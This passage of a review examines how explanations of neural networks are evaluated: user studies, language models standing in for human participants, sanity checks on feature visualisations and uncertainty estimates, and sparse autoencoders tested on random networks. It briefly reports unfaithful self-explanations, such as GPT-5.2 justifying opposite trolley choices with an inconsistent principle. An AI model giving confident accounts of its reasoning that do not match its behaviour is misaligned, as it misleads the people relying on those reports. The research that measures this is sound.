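Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

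| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that used TCAV and received a warning clearly rejected the defective model. The paper concludes that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue if the user already knows which cue to look for.

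The measurements on maps support this conclusion better than the ratings do. The warning made TCAV users more critical of both the normal and the defective model, so the gap between them stayed at one point. The gap was also one point for SmoothGrad users, with or without the warning. People who received a warning but no explanation rated the defective model one point higher than the normal one, so a one-point difference between medians may mean little. Without a warning, all three techniques lowered the defective model's median from 4 to 3, which the paper marks as statistically significant. The explanations may therefore have made people somewhat doubtful without convincing them to reject the model.

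### Information that people cannot see

People may do poorly with an explanation because it lacks the necessary information or because it presents that information in a form they cannot use. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tried to separate these causes by replacing the user with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 defective and 100 normal networks on simple images. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then had to classify the remaining 30 of each kind as defective or normal.

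The classifier reached 72% to 83% accuracy with attribution maps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than chance even on images without the cue. The explanations therefore contained information about the defect, and Cardozo and colleagues suggest that people often cannot see that information.

They also criticise the measures from the earlier study. In an artificial example, a map of random noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD, close to the ideal map's 1.000, while their own method correctly rated the noise at about chance level. But the cue was unknown to their classifier only in the sense that nobody had described it. The classifier had learned from 70 networks with the same defect, an advantage that the engineer in the arthritis example lacks.

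### Which patch matters to a unit

A similar question is whether people can use feature visualisations, which are images synthesised to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Supporters argue that these images isolate what causes the unit to respond. Photographs may be ambiguous, because a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will also appear to respond to dogs' faces.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict the effect of covering part of an image. They tested this on units of InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet:

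1. They chose a photograph that strongly activated the unit.
2. They made two copies and covered a different square in each, 90 by 90 pixels in size. One square lowered the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible.
3. They showed participants nine reference images that explained the unit.
4. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more.

The experiment had five conditions, with 50 online participants in each. Four groups each saw one type of reference: synthetic visualisations, natural photographs that strongly activated the unit, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references. Everyone completed 18 main trials, and the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. Two of the researchers also took the test as experts.

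| Reference images | Online participants | Experts | Average response time, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 | 7.1 seconds |
| Natural | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 | 6.1 seconds |
| Mixed | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 | 7.8 seconds |
| Blurred | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 | 9.0 seconds |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 | 3.9 seconds |

Every kind of reference image helped a little, and the synthetic ones helped no more than ordinary photographs. Even without references, people did better than the 50% expected from guessing. Simple rules did about as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63% accuracy, as did choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast.

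Lack of effort probably does not explain the scores, because people took longer when they had references to study and the experts did only slightly better. The task itself may have limited the scores. A large square cannot isolate a small feature such as an eye, and in some trials the two squares had similar effects on the unit. Accuracy tended to rise when the effects differed more, especially for units in the network's pooling branches. The visualisations may still contain causal information, but the result does not support the claim that they convey it better than photographs.

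### What these studies add, and where they are weak

Studies with people test whether they notice the relevant part of an explanation map, interpret it correctly and make a better decision. When someone fails, the study may not reveal which step went wrong. Randomising weights or cutting connections can show that an explanation depends on the right parts of a model, but not that a person will understand it and make better decisions with it.

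A positive result can also be ambiguous. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, notes that most such studies do not first check whether the explanations are faithful, so they may be detecting only a placebo effect. This risk is greatest when a study measures trust or satisfaction, since even an unfaithful explanation can raise both.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. In a second round, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The gain in accuracy is roughly 15 correct answers out of 700 and could be due to chance.

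Some volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading the explanation. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this how the model would judge police officers. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. When Hong and Roth changed only a quantifier, such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time without an explanation, which left little room for improvement. When GPT-4 wrote the new questions, accuracy was 46% without an explanation and rose by one point with one. A study that used only one kind of question could easily mislead readers about how useful explanations are.

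### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to give the same tasks to language models. The models sometimes reproduce the general conclusions of a human study, but they are much less reliable at reproducing individual answers.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated an existing user study with seven language models in place of the human participants. The original participants had rated explanations of an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, or whether a chemical was safe. They had then predicted the app's decisions. The language models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but the results varied between models and depended on whether a model could see its earlier answers.

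Hong and Roth gave their task to both people and language models. The model's yes-or-no predictions matched the human ones 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, where random guessing would give 50%. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, but only 2 points for people. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the language models judged explanations from three systems and the volunteers only those from GPT-4. The language models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. Even so, a researcher who tested only language models would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped these volunteers.

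One reason for such differences is that a language model can often do the original task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test questions wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model given only the task description and the class names scored above 70%. It must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about that classifier, presumably because the same texts lead both models to the wrong label.

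Explanations added little to this. For a classifier that identified people's professions from biographies, one technique described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The average score on that group of professions was 0.712 with both techniques.

*ConSim* (2025), the earlier study that Poché and colleagues replicated, had tried to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Poché and colleagues found that this created another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only named the predicted class, for example by describing Class_0 as "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every real concept-based technique. They recommend including such an explanation as a control, testing more of the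 classifier's mistakes and using several language models. Three of their four models agreed with each other on about 85% of predictions, but that is not evidence that they agree with people. *ConSim* describes language models as an approximation that does not replace studies with people, and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) argues the same for behavioural research in general.

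The largest recent simulation study used no people at all. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers, for instance on whether a patient had heart disease. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answers for similar cases from the same datasets. If $a_0$ is their accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

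$$G = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

Explanations that raise accuracy from 80% to 85% have a gain of 0.25, because they remove a quarter of the errors. The 18 models' explanations had gains between 0.11 and 0.37. The corresponding gain for the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study is about 0.05, although their task was different. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by another model that gave the same answer, which suggests that they contain information an outside observer lacks.

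Between about 6% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than steer it into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to steer the car into the men.

Such explanations can mislead more capable readers more than less capable ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two language models to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes, then tested the explanations on five other models. The explanations helped the weaker models but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. It is not known whether the same happens with human experts and novices, and testing language models is a poor way to find out.

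*Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares explanations that give rules with explanations that give each feature a numerical weight. It fits a model of human reasoning to each participant's predictions and uses the fitted models as simulated users. These can reproduce typical human errors as well as correct answers, but researchers first have to collect answers from real people to fit them.

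## Gaps in coverage: feature visualisations, uncertainty estimates and sparse autoencoders

Most of the tests described so far examine attribution maps, and researchers built the first of them for image classifiers. They later ran the randomisation checks on text models and object detectors, but with largely the same explanation techniques. Tests for other kinds of technique came later. Feature visualisations date from 2009 and had already become a standard tool for studying image networks when Geirhos and colleagues wrote that this method, unlike attribution maps, "currently lacks good sanity checks". Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye found in 2024 that there was no test designed for the uncertainty estimates that accompany some explanations.

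Sparse autoencoders spread more quickly, and by 2024 researchers had applied them to the commercial language models GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues published the first comparison of trained and random language models across many sizes, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had included a random-weights check in a 2023 paper, but only on a single-layer model.

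### Do visualisations resemble natural images to the network?

Feature visualisations are images synthesised to activate one unit strongly. People use them to explain how a network processes ordinary photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that a good visualisation of "cat" should activate the same units as photographs of cats in every layer that detects something catlike.

They tested this on the output units of Inception-V1, because each output unit has a known class. For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. Let $\rho_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation for two photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average for photographs of different classes, and $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ the average for a photograph and a visualisation of its class. The layer's score is

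$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

The score is 1 if the visualisation resembles the photographs of its class as closely as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them only as closely as a photograph of something else does. For example, if the three correlations were 0.5 between photographs of two cats, 0.3 between photographs of a cat and a pizza, and 0.35 between a photograph of a cat and the "cat" visualisation, the score would be 0.25.

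The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Other similarity measures gave the same result.

Some difference in the earliest layers is acceptable, since a visualisation can have strange colours and textures and still show the right object. But scores were also low in middle layers, including some that other researchers describe as detecting parts of objects. The higher scores near the output are weak evidence for the technique, because the software created each image to activate an output unit.

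The check may be too strict because it compares all the units in a layer, although only some of them matter for a given class. A visualisation could activate the units for whiskers and paws correctly and still get a low score because its odd textures also activate hundreds of unrelated units. Restricting the comparison to the units that most affect the class score would show whether this happens. Even so, the result undermines the usual claim that these images show how the network processes natural ones.

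Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it to make its visualisations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary images. They recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as real images from the dataset.

### What the extremes of a function leave out

A better method of producing the images would not remove every problem. Geirhos and colleagues proved that the strongest and weakest activations of a unit say little about its other activations. Suppose a viewer knows the input that activates a unit $f$ most, the input that activates it least, and both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. For any new input, the viewer can guess the midpoint of the two values and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no other rule can guarantee a smaller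 error. For any rule $D$ that predicts activations from these four facts, some unit fits the same facts and has

$$\max_x \, \lvert f(x) - D(x) \rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

This remains true if the viewer also knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network or that its activation never falls when an input rises.

Two linear functions show how this can happen. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let

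$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at $(0, 0)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1, 1)$, so they have identical visualisations. But at $(1, 0)$, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. A viewer cannot tell from the visualisation which input matters more, or whether the activation at $(1, 0)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. A second theorem extends this last point to neural networks in general.

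A linear function of one input is a straight line, so its two end points determine every value between them. Apart from constant functions, this is the only case in the paper where the extremes are enough for exact predictions. Knowing that a function changes slowly can help with approximate predictions.

The theorems are about guarantees, and a rule that was right about nearly every photograph but badly wrong on one input would still violate the first guarantee. The proof therefore does not show that visualisations usually mislead people. Evidence on that comes from experiments, including the one in which people predicted a unit's response no better with synthetic images than with photographs.

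### Uncertainty estimates for explanations

An attribution map can come with an estimate of its own uncertainty. To get one, a developer produces several maps $E_1, \dots, E_T$ for the same input and calculates their average $\bar{E}$ and, for each feature, their spread:

$$E_\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(E_t - \bar{E}\big)^2}$$

The maps differ because each is computed from a different version of the model. In an ensemble, each map comes from a separate network, trained from different starting weights. Dropout uses one network and switches off a random selection of its units for each map. DropConnect removes random connections instead, and Flipout draws the weights from a learned distribution.

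Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye expect the spread to grow as they randomise more layers, starting from the input, and to be larger if the model was trained on shuffled labels.

One experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, tested two techniques with dropout. It used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

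| Technique | Similarity of the average maps | Similarity of the spread maps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.894 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.252 | 0.510 |

Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye count both techniques as passing, but these figures do not test their expectation that uncertainty would grow. SSIM measures only how much the spread changed, so a large fall in uncertainty would also have produced a low value. For Integrated Gradients, the spread hardly changed.

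Another problem is that the average map and the spread map of Integrated Gradients both went almost blank as the weight test randomised the layers, which suggests that uncertainty fell. Completeness probably explains this. It requires the scores to add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline, and a random network may give nearly the same output for both. When all the scores shrink, their spread shrinks too.

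Dividing the spread by the average would help. If a pixel's score goes from 10 ± 1 to 0.1 ± 0.05, its spread falls to a twentieth, but its relative uncertainty rises from 10% to 50%. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye calculate this ratio for their pictures but do not base the test on it.

Their other experiment, on a small network that predicts house prices in California, comes closer to the stated test because it compares the sizes of the spreads directly.

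| Source of variation | Random weights, Guided Backpropagation | Random weights, LIME | Shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation | Shuffled labels, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only ensembles passed every test, and one of those passes was lenient, because the spread for LIME rose once and then stayed level. With Flipout, uncertainty consistently fell as more layers became random. The paper concludes that dropout always passes, but in these results it failed two of four tests.

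Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye also treat a small spread as a sign that an explanation is correct, which is doubtful. An edge detector returns the same picture for every network in an ensemble, so its spread is zero, although it explains nothing about any of them. The randomisation check would reveal the problem, because the spread would stay at zero, but a doctor who saw only one map and its uncertainty would have no way to notice it.

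### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder looks for structure inside a model. Language models seem to represent many more concepts than a layer has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder tries to recover those directions. If $a$ is the layer's activation for one token (a word or part of a word), the autoencoder approximates it as

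$$a \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

A sparse autoencoder's decoder holds the directions $d_j$, which form the dictionary. Its encoder calculates the strengths $z_j$, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. Each direction paired with its strength is a feature, and a dictionary can contain tens of thousands of them.

There are too many features for people to interpret by hand, so researchers automate the work. One language model takes texts that activate a feature and generates a short description, such as "terms related to measurements". Another uses this description to predict where else the feature is active. The feature gets a high interpretability score if the predictions are accurate.

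Heap and colleagues asked whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
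- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise for each token, so that even two occurrences of the same word looked unrelated.

They then scored 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger for the smallest models. Trained and random models also often had similar scores for how well the autoencoder reconstructed their activations.

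The features found in the random models suggest why. One responded to the word "papers", another to "trainers" and another to "small". A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of numbers, and an autoencoder can find that pattern. If a layer's input is a sparse combination $Dz$ of the directions in $D$, random weights $W$ turn it into $(WD)z$, which combines new directions with the same sparse strengths $z$. The scores fell sharply in the control, which removed this consistency.

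Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained from random models. For each feature, they calculated the share of its total activation that fell on each token in its top examples, then took the entropy of these shares. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "papers", and about 1.39 for one that responds equally to "growth", "development", "investment" and "progress". The average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but tended to stay low in random models.

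High entropy alone does not show that a feature is meaningful, since the control's features had high entropy but their descriptions predicted almost nothing. Informative features also have a high interpretability score, and only the trained models produced features with both. Heap and colleagues therefore object to average scores, which count a feature for the word "papers" as much as one for an abstract concept, but they do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned structure.

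### Replies in defence of the method

Defenders of sparse autoencoders largely accepted the measurements but attributed them to the scoring. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that single-token features are the easiest to describe and predict, so a random model full of them will score well. Another expected the features of random models to look much worse on closer inspection.

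The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 check on a one-layer model. When the model's weights were random, the autoencoder found many single-token features and others that responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code. The researchers could not interpret the second group, and concluded that training gives a model richer structure than the words alone provide. The entropy results support this conclusion. They also show that a researcher who reports only an average score has not ruled out the simpler explanation.

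*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared autoencoders fitted to the trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model scored much better on most of the metrics that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The random model scored better on one metric, which measures whether removing features disrupts one concept without affecting others.

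That metric may be unreliable. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether the suite's metrics give consistent results across repeated runs, agree with known answers on synthetic data, and distinguish better autoencoders from worse ones. Two metrics failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin recommends against using either. One was the metric on which the random model had done better than the trained one. The other measures how well features can remove a spurious correlation. The trained model had one of its clearest leads on that metric, so some of the evidence for the defence is also unreliable.

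Another weakness of automated scores is that a low score can mean either that a feature has no clear meaning or that the language model described a clear meaning poorly (Paulo and Belrose, 2026, *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*).

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. If the usual metrics reward the discovery of real features, an autoencoder that cannot learn its directions should do badly. They trained three restricted versions:

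- Frozen decoder: the directions $d_j$ keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights stay random, so chance largely decides which contexts activate each feature.

The paper's main comparison uses a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The best restricted version scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. For probing, which tests how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, and for causal editing they were 0.73 and 0.72. For example, an edit succeeds if changing the features for "Paris" makes the model place the city in Japan but still say its people speak French.

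These figures come from different restricted versions, and no single version matched the trained autoencoder on all of them. The table gives the results for one popular design, with about 160 features active at a time. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
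|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version matches the trained one on editing but does much worse on probing with five features. The frozen decoder does well on probing but poorly on editing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7, compared with the 0.5 expected from guessing.

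Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other layers, one of them from a larger model. Across all three layers, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the comparisons could easily have missed some real differences. The restricted versions came close, but the word "match" in the paper's abstract is too strong.

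The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Suppose a feature has the direction $u$, at right angles to the random start $r$, and both have length 1. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

has a similarity of 0.8 with the start, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with the feature, about 30 times what chance would give. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. That rules out an exact match but leaves room for a useful partial one. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681, but even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 with the feature.

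On the other two layers, the editing scores mean very little. The score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would get about 0 for the first and 1 for the second, which averages to 0.5. Nearly all the restricted versions scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on these layers, and the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen decoder scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing.

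The evidence against single-feature probing is stronger. Korznikov and colleagues explain that the test picks the best feature for each concept from tens of thousands of candidates, some of which will fit by chance.

### Known features in synthetic data

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each example. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 features and the correct number active at a time, an advantage they would not have on real data.

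In the more realistic setting, some features were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so they would have looked about equally good on that metric alone. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%.

The task was difficult but possible. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200, whereas BatchTopK recovered 3. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule of keeping a fixed number of features for every example. The advantage did not extend to real activations, where restricted versions of TopK were also competitive with the trained one.

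They say their findings criticise current evaluation methods, not sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each metric.

### Random controls and reproducibility

Some researchers now apply this kind of control to their own claims. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect whether a language model had been through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). The effect was about 16 times the normal variation between training runs. The researchers then replaced the trained dictionary with 32,768 random directions, keeping the number of active features about the same, and the effect was just as large ($z = -16.4$, against $-15.9$). They concluded that the detector works but is not evidence about the autoencoder's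 features, so they do not call the effect an "SAE signature". The control used only one random dictionary.

A random control is harder to interpret if it also changes how many features are active. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) counted the features whose estimated effect on a model's output exceeded a fixed threshold. The trained autoencoder had 328. Replacing its decoder with random directions reduced the count to 225, but replacing its encoder with a random one raised it to 3,040, because a random encoder activates nearly every feature. A higher count therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder is better. In a toy model with 50 known causal directions, the autoencoders recovered none of them in 24 runs.

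Another approach is to train the autoencoder several times and see which features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that automated interpretability scores could be high on both a trained and a random version of GPT-2, but the features from the random version did not recur when the autoencoder was trained from a different random seed. The paper proposes stability across seeds as an additional test.

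Autoencoders trained from different seeds may learn more similar features if they train for longer. According to *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reconstruction of a small arithmetic model's activations stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, when dictionaries from separate runs were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity then rose over more than 1,000 further passes, to about 2.4 times the random level. A developer who stops training when reconstruction levels off could therefore get features that depend mostly on the seed. Features that recur across seeds may still reflect the text rather than the model's computation, so failing a stability check is more informative than passing it, as with the other checks.

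### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests of noise produce about 500 positive results.

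*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations of random networks are the same kind of error. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the simplest cases. In others, the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. The paper therefore proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, which requires three choices: the questions $q$ that the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure $D$ of how wrong an answer is. The quality of an explanation $e$ is its average error,

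$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(q(f),\, e(q)\big)\big]$$

where $q(f)$ is the true answer for the model and $e(q)$ is the answer the explanation gives. The infidelity metric described earlier has this form. Its questions ask how far the output falls when the experimenter subtracts something from the input, and its measure of error is the squared difference.

The researcher should then test the result against explicit alternatives. Suppose $T$ is a score for how well the explanation fits. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ random versions of the network and calculates

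$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where the count is the number of random versions that score at least as well as the real network. With 20 random versions, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a small number can be enough for the usual threshold.

The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that read information from a layer's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

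The other layers can still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training added to that. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, the input embeddings of a Pythia model already explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the final trained layers did clearly better than random ones.

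The choice of alternative therefore matters as much as the test. Comparison with a fully random network shows whether training made any difference. Randomising one block shows whether that block made a difference, and comparison with a partly trained model shows when the difference appeared. The paper acknowledges that researchers could still pick questions that favour a particular explanation, and recommends that they state their choices so that readers can judge them. It does not apply the framework to exploratory work or to studies of what people understand.

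A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit the real network equally well, even if they all pass the comparison with a random network. In the paper's example, two internal units, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input $X$ of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One explanation is that the network works through $A$ alone, and another is that it works through $B$ alone. Both predict every output correctly, and they are equally simple. Forcing $A$ to 0 when the input is 1 refutes the first, because the network still outputs 1. Forcing $B$ to 0 refutes the second in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both units.
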